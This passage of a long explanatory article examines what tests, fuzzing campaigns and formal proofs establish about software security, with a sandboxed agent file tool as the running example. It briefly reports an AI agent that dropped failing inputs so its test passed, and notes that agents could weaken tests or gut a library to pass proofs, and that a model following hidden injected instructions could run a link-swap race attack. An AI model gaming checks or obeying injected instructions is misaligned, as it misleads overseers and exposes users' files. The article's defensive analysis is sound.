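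Of the agent's tests, 78% checked a property stated in documentation. This is encouraging for a file tool whose package page documents containment, but the agent is more likely to miss an unwritten security rule. Its instructions also limit it to properties that the code is claimed to have, and tell it to leave out some valid inputs rather than risk generating invalid ones. Both choices reduce false alarms for maintainers, but they are poor choices for security testing because attackers can send inputs that no legitimate caller would.

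An agent can also remove evidence of a bug from its own tests. In one session, an agent reported a failure in a PyTorch function, then finished with a test that passed because it no longer generated the failing inputs. Naziri and colleagues recommend that agents record the inputs they exclude.

### How far a pass extends

If a generator draws its inputs independently, the 3/N rule from the previous section applies. If the default 100 tests all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the generator's inputs break the property. The bound applies only to the generator's own distribution, which may not resemble ordinary use or an attack.

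A generator that can produce every valid input in principle may almost never produce some of them. Ng and colleagues give the example of a generator for whole numbers that returns 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, and so on. It returns a number above 30 only about once in two billion draws, so any realistic test run would probably miss a bug that affects only those numbers. Sampling also cannot establish whether a generator omits some inputs altogether. Ng and colleagues cite a generator of paired states for secrecy tests that had missed a large part of the possibilities.

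Their remedy is Basalt, a library that lets programmers prove facts about the same generator code they run. For Cedar, a tool derived a new generator from a formal description of valid policies and automatically proved that it produces only valid inputs and can produce all of them. A language model then proved facts about the generator's distribution, such as that at least 27% of the generated schemas allow more than one combination of user type, action and resource type, provided the generator's settings permit such schemas. Proofs like these rule out accidental gaps, but a person or a model still has to decide which inputs to test often. The formal description matters too. *Trace-Guided Synthesis of Effectful Test Generators* (2026) explains that a description that omits the core of a property can yield generators whose tests would never reveal a violation.

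An adaptive attacker can exploit these decisions. The generators for an open-source tool are often public, and a capable model can read them to learn which inputs they rarely or never produce, then write a generator for those inputs. If a generator appends names to "/data/work" but never creates a link, a million passing tests are strong evidence about neighbouring directories but no evidence about links. An attacker who has read the generator would know to try links first.

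## What does a fuzzing campaign that finds nothing establish?

A property-based generator reflects its author's guesses about which inputs might cause failures. A fuzzer needs fewer guesses, because it tries far more inputs and uses feedback from the running program to choose the next ones. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that Google had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects by fuzzing alone, on more than 25,000 machines. Because fuzzing finds so many bugs, a null result (a campaign that finds no flaw) is some evidence of security. The strength of that evidence depends on how the fuzzer chose its inputs and which failures it could recognise.

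### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

The most popular fuzzers, such as AFL and LibFuzzer, are coverage-guided. A campaign runs as follows:

1. The tester writes a harness and supplies a few sample inputs, called seeds. For an image library, the seeds might be small image files, and the harness would pass each one to the decoder.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed and changes it at random, for instance by flipping bits or deleting bytes.
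3. It runs the program on the result, while extra instructions in the compiled program record which branches the run takes.
4. If the run takes a new branch, or takes a known branch much more often than before, the fuzzer adds the input to its seeds. Otherwise it discards the input.
5. It returns to step 2, often thousands of times a second.

Step 4 can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find a flaw. Suppose a flaw lies behind a check that compares a four-byte header with the correct one, one byte at a time. A random header passes about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A guided fuzzer that changes one random byte per attempt gets the first byte right about once in 1,024 attempts. It keeps that input, because getting further through the check takes a new branch, and then works on the second byte. If it always works on its latest seed, it passes the whole check after about 4,100 attempts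 on average. It would lose this advantage if the program compared all four bytes in a single step, because there would be no intermediate branches to detect.

Fuzzing usually detects a bug by the crash it causes, but many memory errors do not cause a crash. For example, a program that reads slightly past the end of a buffer often gets whatever is stored there and carries on. Testers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that turn such errors into crashes. The best known, AddressSanitizer, surrounds blocks of memory with forbidden zones and stops the program if it accesses one or uses a block it has already released. Other sanitizers detect errors such as the use of uninitialised memory.

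### Estimating the chance of something new

After a day without a crash, the tester has to decide whether to continue. AFL displays the time since it last found a new path through the program, but this figure fluctuates. Twelve hours into one campaign, it was about 18 minutes. Twelve hours later, it was 31 seconds, although new paths had become much rarer.

That campaign comes from Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, who borrowed a better measure from ecology. Biologists who sample insects in a rain forest use the species they have caught only once to estimate how much they have missed. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species is the behaviour it produces, such as the path it takes and whether it crashes. If f₁ behaviours have appeared exactly once in n runs, the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is about

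f₁ / n.

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German naval codes. To see why it works, let pᵢ be the chance that a random input shows behaviour i, and suppose each input shows exactly one behaviour. After n runs, the expected chance that the next input shows something new is

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ,

because behaviour i must have been absent n times and then appear. The expected number of behaviours seen exactly once is Σ n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives almost the same sum, with an exponent of n − 1 in place of n. The tester needs to know neither the probabilities nor how many behaviours exist. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks the estimate on simulated naval messages, each encoded with a three-letter key. In 2,000 messages, 802 keys appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages,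 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

Suppose a fuzzer has run a program a billion times, and 500 behaviours have appeared exactly once. The estimated probability that the next run will reveal a new behaviour is 500/10⁹, or 5 in 10 million. At 2,000 runs a second, the fuzzer can expect a new behaviour about every 17 minutes. Most new behaviours are harmless, so this probability is an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the probability that the next generated input would reveal a flaw. The bound covers only flaws that the oracle can detect.

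Böhme's own example was a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, with AFL and AddressSanitizer:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance of a new path | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 1.6 minutes |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 8 in 10 million | 15 minutes |

After a week and 973 million inputs, AFL still had not found a crash. By a related estimate, it had found 99.7% of the paths it could ever reach with that setup.

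For the billion runs above, the 3/N rule would give a much smaller upper bound on the failure rate, about three in a billion, because it concerns only failures, while f₁/n counts every new behaviour. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) fuzzed four programs with real bugs, without coverage guidance, and compared the Good-Turing estimate, f₁/n, with how often the bugs actually turned up. On average, the estimate was between about 125 and 3,600 times too high, depending on the program.

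Part of the excess comes from counting pieces of code instead of whole paths, as testers often do. A single run can then reveal many new "behaviours". In Lee and Böhme's example, an imaginary program's hundredth run enters a rarely visited region and executes about a thousand new blocks of code. The number of blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f₁/n becomes 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Their dependency-aware estimator counts the runs that contain at least one block seen once. There are three such runs in the hundred, so the estimate is 0.03.

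The correction works well for unguided fuzzing. In one 24-hour campaign on the font library FreeType, 425 blocks of code were reached only once, by just 59 runs. Among the same number of further inputs, 58 reached code that the first day's inputs had not. The new estimate was still about 40 to 350 times too high as a bound on the risk of real bugs, because most newly reached code contains no bug.

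### When the fuzzer learns as it goes

Both the Good-Turing estimate and the 3/N rule assume that the fuzzer draws every input independently from one fixed distribution. A guided fuzzer violates this assumption whenever it saves a seed. In the four-byte example, if all four bytes of the original seed are wrong, the first attempt cannot reach the flaw. Once the fuzzer has saved an input with three correct bytes, each attempt based on that input has a one in 1,024 chance of reaching it. An average over the whole campaign would include thousands of attempts that had no chance of success.

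This effect is called adaptive bias. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing "systematically and substantially" understate the risk that remains after guided campaigns. An engineer who trusts them may stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of replacement, and Lee and Böhme later tested both on guided campaigns against eight programs. One kind counts only the blocks seen once since the fuzzer last saved a seed, and its estimates were typically about 2,600 times too low. The other makes a separate estimate for each seed and weights it by how likely the fuzzer is to pick that seed. Its estimates were typically about 70 times too high, or about 33 times when it counted runs instead of blocks. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating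 it, but with an error this large, the tester has only a rough idea of when to stop.

Another proposal is to keep fuzzing until the number of behaviours seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The argument is that coverage feedback no longer helps much by then, so its bias should be small. Böhme's libjpeg-turbo campaign had not reached that point after a day, with 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice. At a workshop in February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues presented a plan to test the idea, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They will fuzz the same programs with and without coverage feedback and check whether the two estimates of the total reachable code agree at that point. They will also fuzz artificial programs whose reachable code they know exactly, with 30 week-long runs each. They published the design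 before running the experiments, so the rule remains untested. They also cite earlier work in which almost no real program showed clear signs of running out of new code after a week of fuzzing.

### The cost of the next bug

A maker might hope that an attacker would need an enormous budget to find what a long campaign missed. Böhme and Falk provide some support for this. They analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs with AFL and LibFuzzer. They found that doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs twice as fast, but that finding more bugs in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor for each additional bug.

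The reason is that each remaining bug is rarer than the last. If a random input triggers a bug with probability p, a fuzzer will probably find the bug once it has tried more than 1/p inputs. Suppose one bug needs about a thousand inputs, another ten thousand, another a hundred thousand, and so on. Then the fuzzer must try about ten times as many inputs to find each additional bug. Böhme and Falk reproduced the pattern they had observed by simulating bugs with probabilities spread out in this way. The pattern would not hold if all the bugs were equally rare.

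The paper calculates that 512 machines would need less than a minute to crash 166 programs that one machine crashes in almost six hours. This figure comes from compressing the timescale of recorded campaigns, not from running 512 machines. The method assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead, so real attackers would do somewhat worse. The XML library libxml2 was also an exception to the pattern, because its coverage rose unexpectedly after a long campaign.

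Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, rents a hundred times as many for a month, and finds and fixes five critical ones. An attacker with 250 million machines, a hundred times as many again, would find at most about five more in a month. This is reassuring only if the attacker runs the same fuzzer. Cornelius Aschermann, a practitioner whose reaction they collected, pointed out that better ways of changing inputs and better feedback can reduce the resources needed to find a bug "by orders of magnitude". For example, a fuzzer that uses the grammar of an input format can cover more code with much less computing power, and a model that reads the source code can look for bugs without sampling inputs at all.

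### Whose inputs the figures describe

The estimates of residual risk and the cost curve describe the inputs that one fuzzer produces from one set of seeds through one harness. In a footnote, Böhme limits his statistical claims to the inputs AFL can generate from the available seeds. Like the 3/N bound, these figures do not measure the chance that an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately will succeed.

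A longer campaign may not help either. If the fuzzer can never produce an input that triggers a certain flaw, then pᵢ for that flaw is zero, and the flaw adds nothing to the sum behind the Good-Turing estimate. The estimate can fall towards zero while the flaw remains as easy to exploit as before. The clearest case is a harness that never runs the flawed code.

### A simple flaw in a heavily fuzzed library

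Network Security Services (NSS) is the cryptography library of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Ormandy (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, found that when NSS verified certain digital signatures, it copied the signature into a 2,048-byte buffer without checking that it would fit. A larger signature overwrote adjacent data that determined which functions the program would call next, so an attacker might have been able to take control of the program. Three ordinary commands were enough to create an oversized signature and crash NSS.

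The mistake dated from 2003 and had been exploitable since 2012. NSS was one of the first projects covered by OSS-Fuzz, the public fuzzing service Google launched in 2016, and Mozilla also ran its own fuzzers. The vulnerable code had good coverage, and AddressSanitizer would have detected the overflow immediately. Ormandy found the bug with an experimental fuzzer, but saw no reason why a rudimentary one could not have found it earlier.

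He traced the failure to how the testers had divided the work. One harness fuzzed the component that decodes certificates and keys. It could have produced an oversized key, but it discarded every decoded object without using it to verify a signature. Other harnesses ran the verification code, but only with fixed certificates built into them, so they could not send it an oversized signature. OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of all the harnesses in one report, which made the vulnerable code appear well tested. Another year of fuzzing with the same harnesses would have improved the statistics but could not have found this flaw.

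Ormandy recommended that the decoding harness use the objects it creates, and that OSS-Fuzz report coverage separately for each fuzzer. He also objected to the 10,000-byte limit on generated inputs, since NSS has no such limit and mistakes often occur at extremes. But the limit does not explain why the fuzzers missed this overflow, because a few kilobytes are enough to trigger it.

New harnesses have since exposed old flaws in other projects. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports 26 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found after language models had written or improved its harnesses. All were in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One vulnerability, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably existed for two decades, and Google believes the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. In one project, the new harnesses raised coverage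 from 77 lines of code to 5,434.

A harness can also raise false alarms. In one of Google's examples, a harness released a block of memory that the compression library Snappy still needed. AddressSanitizer correctly reported the error, but the mistake was in the harness.

### Code that has run is not code that has run every way

One of the 26 vulnerabilities was in cJSON, a library for reading a common data format. A human had already written a harness for the vulnerable function, but a different harness found the flaw. Google explains that line coverage cannot capture every state a program may be in, since the same lines can behave differently under different settings.

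Coverage feedback can even lead a fuzzer to discard the input it needs. Ormandy illustrates this with a small program that accepts several commands. One command writes as many bytes as the user requests into a 128-byte buffer, so it can overflow. Another command calls the same routine but always asks for exactly 128 bytes. An input that uses the safe command runs all the code of the dangerous one, plus a little of its own. A fuzzer that trims its seeds to a smaller set with the same coverage can therefore drop the input with the dangerous command as redundant. Ormandy's experimental fuzzer also recorded which function had called which, so it would have kept both inputs.

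The link flaw in the reference file server is hard to find for a similar reason. It occurs when two outcomes happen in the same request. The five hand-written tests already produce both outcomes in separate requests, so a guided fuzzer that started from those tests would reach no new branch by combining the outcomes in one request. It could still find the combination by chance, but coverage feedback would not guide it there.

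### An escape that never crashes

Even if the fuzzer produces an input that triggers a flaw, the oracle may not detect it. For example, when the file tool's flawed prefix check lets a request escape, the program does not crash and there is no memory error for AddressSanitizer to report.

Suppose that one generated request in a thousand names an existing file in a neighbouring directory with a matching prefix. In a billion runs, the tool will leak files about a million times, yet the maker can truthfully report a billion runs without a crash. The Good-Turing estimate would not reveal the leaks either, because a forbidden request takes the same path through the code as a permitted one and so, by Böhme's definition, belongs to a species that the fuzzer has already found.

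The tester can fix this by giving the fuzzer a better oracle. As in a property-based test, the tester can put random markers in the outside files, then have the harness crash whenever a marker appears in a response. The harness must also ensure that the requested file exists, because a request for a nonexistent file leaks nothing. For example, before each request it could create a marked file at whatever outside path the fuzzer has chosen, on a disk used only for testing.

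These changes make the prefix flaw easy to find. If the fuzzer deletes one random character from the twenty-character seed "/data/work/notes.txt", it has a one in twenty chance of deleting the slash after "work". The request then becomes "/data/worknotes.txt", which is outside the allowed directory but passes the flawed check, so the tool returns the marker and the harness crashes. Even at a hundred requests a second, a fuzzer would probably find the flaw within seconds. The same harness would never find the link flaw, however long it ran, because it creates ordinary files but no links.

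## What does a formal proof establish?

A fuzzer or a property-based test tries inputs one at a time, so the untried ones remain uncertain. A formal proof is an argument about the program's instructions and can cover every input at once, including inputs that no generator would produce. A separate program, called a proof checker, confirms that every step of the argument follows from the rules of the logic.

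### A containment theorem

Suppose the file tool treats a requested path as a list of names, so that "/data/work/notes.txt" becomes "data", "work", "notes.txt". It starts with an empty list and goes through the names from left to right. It ignores "." and empty names, removes the last entry when it meets "..", and appends any other name. It accepts the request only if the finished list begins with "data" and "work", and it then opens the path that the list spells out. A specification for this design could be:

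*For every requested text p, if the tool accepts p, the path it opens consists of "data", "work" and possibly further names, none of which is "..".*

The proof takes three steps:

1. The empty list contains no "..".
2. If the list contains no ".." before the tool processes a name, it contains none afterwards, because the tool only ever removes entries or appends names other than "..". The finished list therefore contains no "..", however long the request was.
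3. The tool accepts only lists that begin with "data" and "work", so every path it opens has the required form.

This short argument covers all 10³² paths of twenty characters that nobody could test one by one, and longer ones too.

The same theorem is false for the reference server's old check, which compared characters instead of names. A proof would have to show that every path starting with the characters "/data/work" has "work" as its second name, but "/data/work-private/keys.txt" is a counterexample. An attempted proof would fail at that step even if nobody had thought of neighbouring directories. A failed attempt does not always mean there is a bug, since the prover may have missed a valid argument.

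A tool that refused every request would also satisfy the specification. The maker must therefore also prove that the tool accepts every path of the permitted form, just as the sorting test needed a second property to catch lost entries.

### What a proof takes for granted

Proof checkers let us accept proofs from an unreliable author. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. An agent that writes its own tests can weaken them until they pass, but it cannot get a sound checker to accept a false step. The agent could still cheat by changing the specification, so someone else has to control that.

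A proof's trusted base is everything the proof assumes to be correct. For the containment theorem, this includes the checker, the formal account of what the programming language means, and the compiler that turns the program into machine code. The theorem also has a verification boundary, which separates code covered by a machine-checked proof from code that is not. Here the boundary is at the call that asks the operating system to open a file. The theorem fixes the text of the path passed to that call, but unverified code decides which file the path refers to.

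A proof's trusted base, meaning everything it assumes is correct, can be long. For proofs about SP1, a virtual machine, the Ethereum Foundation lists an official description of the processor's instructions, the tools that translate this description and the program into the proof language, the theorem statements, and any axioms the proofs rely on. If somebody runs a program written in the proof language Lean, they must also trust Lean's runtime. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in the runtime used by a verified compression library.

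A proof may also be about a model of the program rather than the program itself. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that this led to 16 code changes fixing bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on timing). They work for a verification company and call this a very effective way to find bugs, but they don't think it settles whether the code is correct. Developers still have to check that the running code matches the model. Amazon's Cedar team does this with random tests, while other projects prove theorems about the source code or the compiled program.

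### Three strengths of result

Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified" software. For a security claim, the most important difference is what the theorem establishes about the program's behaviour.

The weakest of three common results is a proof that a program never crashes or makes memory errors. It rules out buffer overflows and similar faults, which attackers often use to take control of a program. The specification is nearly the same for every program, so writing it requires little thought about what the program is for. But such a proof could hold for the file tool with the flawed prefix check, on every possible input, because the tool leaks files without crashing.

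Functional correctness is a much stronger property. It means that the program does what a full description of its behaviour requires. For a decompressor, the description would state the correct output for every compressed input. Whether functional correctness implies security depends on the description. If the file tool's description defined "inside" as "begins with the characters /data/work", a functionally correct tool would leak the neighbouring directory.

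A security property, such as isolation or secrecy, restricts what an attacker can achieve through any sequence of actions. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of several such properties for the software library of the messaging service Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The proofs concern the library's unmodified machine code for Arm processors. A human guided one AI agent in writing the specifications, and other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description. A reviewer therefore has much less to read than the full proof, though 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully.

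### The seL4 microkernel

All three kinds of result have been proved for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation should do, then proved that the C code can do only what the specification allows. This proof of functional correctness also rules out crashes and memory errors in that code. Separately, they proved that the specification enforces isolation, so a program can't read or change another's data without permission. Because the C code does only what the specification allows, it enforces isolation too.

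In the diagram by Colias Group (2025), the chain continues from the C code to the kernel binary, the machine code that a processor runs. This last link matters because a compiler can introduce a flaw into correct source code.

The developers openly state that their original proof assumed the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. The link to the binary has since removed the need to trust the compiler on the processors it covers. The hardware assumption includes correct management of the processor's caches. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be switched off or trusted. The secrecy result does not cover timing, so a program might still learn something by measuring how long an operation takes.

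An attacker can also use such a list to choose where to look. Someone attacking a system built on seL4 would do better to examine the devices, the timing and the ordinary programs that run on top of the kernel than to search for a buffer overflow in the verified C code.

Few projects followed seL4 because the proof took so much work. According to Kleppmann, the 2009 version of the microkernel had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day of a specialist's work for each line of code.

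### Turning fuzz harnesses into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented a far larger effort, in collaboration with the company Theorem. The team took 123 open-source libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz service and proved that tests based on them never crash. It used the libraries' existing fuzz harnesses instead of writing specifications.

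Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, a paper critical of the approach, describe how it works:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. AddressSanitizer and a second sanitizer turn memory errors and other undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. An automatic step combines this program with a formal description of the processor and of a Linux process, and produces the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
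3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof language, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a genuine bug, it repairs the library. The automatic step then produces a new theorem for the repaired program, and Claude proves that one.

An agent could cheat in step 4 by rewriting the library so that it does almost nothing and therefore cannot crash. To discourage this, the team penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affected, and audited every change.

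The work covers 239 entry points, the functions through which a fuzzer feeds inputs to a harness. It proves that each program exits normally, with no memory error or failed assertion, for every input smaller than 64 MB. The 64 MB limit is a setting, and raising it requires producing and proving the theorem again. Some harnesses check for more than crashes. For example, a harness might compress data, decompress it and fail if the result differs from the original. Proving that this harness never fails also proves that the round trip works for every input below the limit.

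OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read these lines, because the proof checker verifies them automatically.

Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML. Others appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try. The 10,000-byte limit that Ormandy criticised in the NSS fuzzers would have excluded these inputs. A proof covers large and rare inputs as well as small and common ones.

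A sound proof about a program rules out every bug that would make the theorem false, because a false theorem has no valid proof. But the program can still have bugs that leave the theorem true.

Some of the proofs covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard interpreter. The two interpreters agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the 850 or so disagreements were known edge cases. Random testing was still useful after the proof because it could reveal places where the formal description differed from the real CPython.

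According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks, compared with seL4's 20 person-years. The comparison overstates the newer project's advantage, because seL4's developers had to write and prove a full description of a kernel's behaviour, while most of the new theorems only exclude crashes. The computing also costs money, and Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating proofs among the things that must fall before verification becomes routine. Still, checking at this scale was not available to most open-source projects a year earlier.

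### From a modelled machine to a real one

The theorems apply to single-threaded RISC-V programs that contain all their library code in one file. Most people run the same libraries on x86 or Arm processors, often with several threads, and load shared code when the program starts. OpenNET lists threads, this dynamic loading and abnormal hardware behaviour as risks that the proofs leave open. Extending proofs to another processor can be a large job. The seL4 project, for example, had to complete separate security proofs for 64-bit Arm.

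A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a step towards more common machines. Starting in mid-September, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 built a Lean model of 64-bit x86 programs running under Linux and proved a security property of a program that uses glibc, the C library on most Linux systems. Leip believes this is the first published proof to cover such a program's whole run, from when Linux starts it to when it exits.

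The x86 version is much harder because glibc does a lot of work before the program's own code starts. During start-up, it typically runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the simpler library in Anthropic's study. It also chooses routines optimised for the processor it is running on. Zellic's proof had to handle a text-comparison routine with 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the corresponding musl routine on RISC-V has 14 instructions and four jumps.

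Zellic's theorem specifies how every run that gets past start-up must end. It also allows a run to crash during start-up, but limits what the run can output before crashing. The theorem makes three narrow assumptions: the processor matches the one in Zellic's test machine, Linux never refuses a request for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the process. The last assumption is the most demanding on an ordinary computer shared by several programs. The work shows that x86 proofs are possible, but it does not cover 123 libraries.

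### One caller or every legal caller

A fuzz harness is an odd choice of specification, because its author wrote it to feed data into a library quickly. Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls. A proof about the harness therefore covers only one way of using the library, and other programs may use it differently.

They illustrate this with a small library that reads a block of data in pieces. It tracks its position, and each read should stop at the end of the block. By mistake, the code compares the requested size with the size of the whole block instead of the part that remains. The harness opens a block, reads once and closes it. At that first read the position is zero, so the whole block remains and the mistake has no effect. The theorem that this harness never crashes is therefore true for every input.

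Now suppose another program opens a 64-byte block, reads 40 bytes, then requests 40 more. Only 24 bytes remain, but the code allows the second read because 40 is less than 64, and it reads 16 bytes past the end. The program is using the library correctly, since the library is meant for reading blocks in pieces.

A proof could have missed the NSS overflow because of the same gap. A proof that the decoding harness never crashes would have been correct, but it would not have covered the flawed verification code.

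Lim and colleagues propose verification harnesses to fix this. A harness interprets the input bytes as a sequence of calls, such as open, read, read, close. It skips any call that would break the library's rules, such as a read after the block is closed, so each input corresponds to a legal caller. If every legal sequence within the size limit corresponds to some input, a proof about the harness covers all such callers. In the example, the proof would fail because it requires that the position never pass the end of the block, and the second read moves it past the end.

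AI agents wrote verification harnesses for 29 of the libraries in Anthropic's study, using the code and documentation to work out each library's rules. On average, the new harnesses called 89.3% of a library's functions, compared with 22.1% for the original fuzz harnesses. Proofs that used the original harnesses may have covered more than 22.1% of the security risk, because people who write harnesses tend to choose functions that process untrusted data, and those are often the ones that matter most for security. The percentages count only which functions a harness calls, so a harness could reach 100% while calling them in just one order.

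Nobody has yet proved these harnesses crash-free, which is the proposal's weakness. Lim and colleagues published them as challenges for others. The proofs will be harder because the prover can no longer follow one fixed sequence of calls and must find facts that remain true after any number of them. But fuzz testing with the new harnesses has already exposed new bugs.

They also show that the difficulty has moved to writing and reviewing the specification. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and another encryption library, each with more than 2,000 functions, because people could not properly review a harness of that size, and an unreviewed harness makes a poor specification. In some libraries, the harnesses also omit functions that access the file system, which a file tool needs.

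For agent tooling, "every legal caller" may be too narrow. A program that calls a compression library can normally be expected to follow the library's rules, but a file tool takes its requests from a language model, which may be following an attacker's hidden instructions. The tool's harness should therefore cover every request a client can send, in any order. A harness that checks only for crashes will still miss an escape. Adding the leak-detecting markers from the fuzzing example turns the theorem that the harness never crashes into a theorem about containment.

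### Can specifications keep up?

Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, objects more generally that specifications never fully capture what people want. Better harnesses would not remove this problem. Suppose a hospital wants only doctors with US citizenship to see certain records, but its software also admits nurse practitioners with US citizenship. If nobody wrote the rule down, an AI system cannot find the error from the code alone. Someone may even have to decide what the rule should be. Saxe adds that modern programs depend on systems run by other organisations, whose code the prover cannot see.

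A proof can also remain valid after the protection it seems to offer is lost. Saxe imagines a theorem that running safe data cannot read secrets, change protected files or gain extra privileges. A program downloads data from trusted websites and runs it. If an attacker has taken over one of those sites, its data may no longer be safe, and the theorem does not apply to unsafe data.

Kleppmann made the opposite case ten months earlier, but he accepts most of this. He expected AI to make verification common by removing the expert labour of writing proofs, its main cost. He also predicted that the specification would then become the difficult part, and asked how anyone would know that the proved properties were the ones they cared about. He answered that writing a specification is still far quicker than writing a proof by hand. Anthropic's study supports his prediction about cost, perhaps sooner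 than he expected, since he wrote in December 2025 that an expert still had to guide the process.

They disagree about how much software has rules that someone can state briefly and correctly. Saxe himself counts memory corruption among the easy bugs, since finding it requires no knowledge of an organisation's rules. The Anthropic study mostly addresses this class. Hospital permissions are at the other extreme, because their rules are hard to state. The file tool is in between. Its main rule fits in one sentence, but somebody still has to decide whether editing a hard-linked file counts as an escape.

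Saxe's objection also applies to testing. A tester who does not know that nurse practitioners should be refused has no oracle for that case and will record a pass. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer tests to proofs, and writing a specification at least forces someone to ask who should be refused. It does give readers good reason to distrust the word "verified" when the theorem is not supplied. Kleppmann is less convincing when he says the risk that AI agents may lose subtleties in translating between ordinary and formal language is manageable, because an adaptive attacker will look for exactly those subtleties.

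### When the disk changes between check and use

The containment theorem above covers only the text of a path, so a path that leads outside through a link still satisfies it. To rule out such paths, the specification must also describe the state of the file system.

Let s be the state of the disk, including all its links, and let real(s, p) be the location that path p leads to in that state. The tool first computes real(s₀, p) and accepts the request only if the result is inside "/data/work". It then asks the operating system to open p. By that time the disk may be in another state, s₁, so the tool actually opens the file at real(s₁, p). The proof is simple if the two states are the same:

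*If real(s₀, p) is inside the allowed directory and s₁ = s₀, the tool opens a file inside the allowed directory.*

Nothing in the tool makes s₁ equal to s₀. An attacker who can write to "/data/work" while the tool is running can proceed as follows:

1. The attacker creates an ordinary file, "/data/work/report", and has the tool read it.
2. The tool finds that the file is inside the allowed directory and accepts the request.
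3. Before the tool opens the file, the attacker replaces it with a link to "/etc/passwd".
4. The tool opens "/data/work/report", follows the link and returns a file from outside.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The checker correctly accepted the proof, but the theorem doesn't apply because its condition that s₁ = s₀ is false, as in Saxe's example of the compromised website. The attacker doesn't need good timing. If each swap has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing in the gap, the probability that at least one of 5,000 independent attempts succeeds is more than 99%. An agent with both a file tool and a command tool could carry out both halves of the attack if it followed hidden instructions to do so.

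The maker could instead try to prove a theorem that allows other programs to change the disk between any two steps. The theorem is false for the check-then-open design, because another program can change the disk after the check and before the file is opened. It could be true for a design that asks the operating system to find the file, check its location and open it in a single operation, which Linux supports. The proof would then assume that the kernel carries out that operation correctly, so this part of the kernel would become part of the trusted base.

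## Where have flaws been found in formally verified software?

A file tool can leak files even when a proof about it is correct, because the proof assumes something false. The known flaws in other verified software were in code that the proof did not cover, in the trusted base, in the specification, or in the proof itself, where somebody had told the checker to accept a statement without proof.

### Fuzzing a verified library

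Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, in the proof language Lean. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, presented the work under the heading "AI Proved It Correct". One of the main theorems the agents proved is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. It covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker can send any file.

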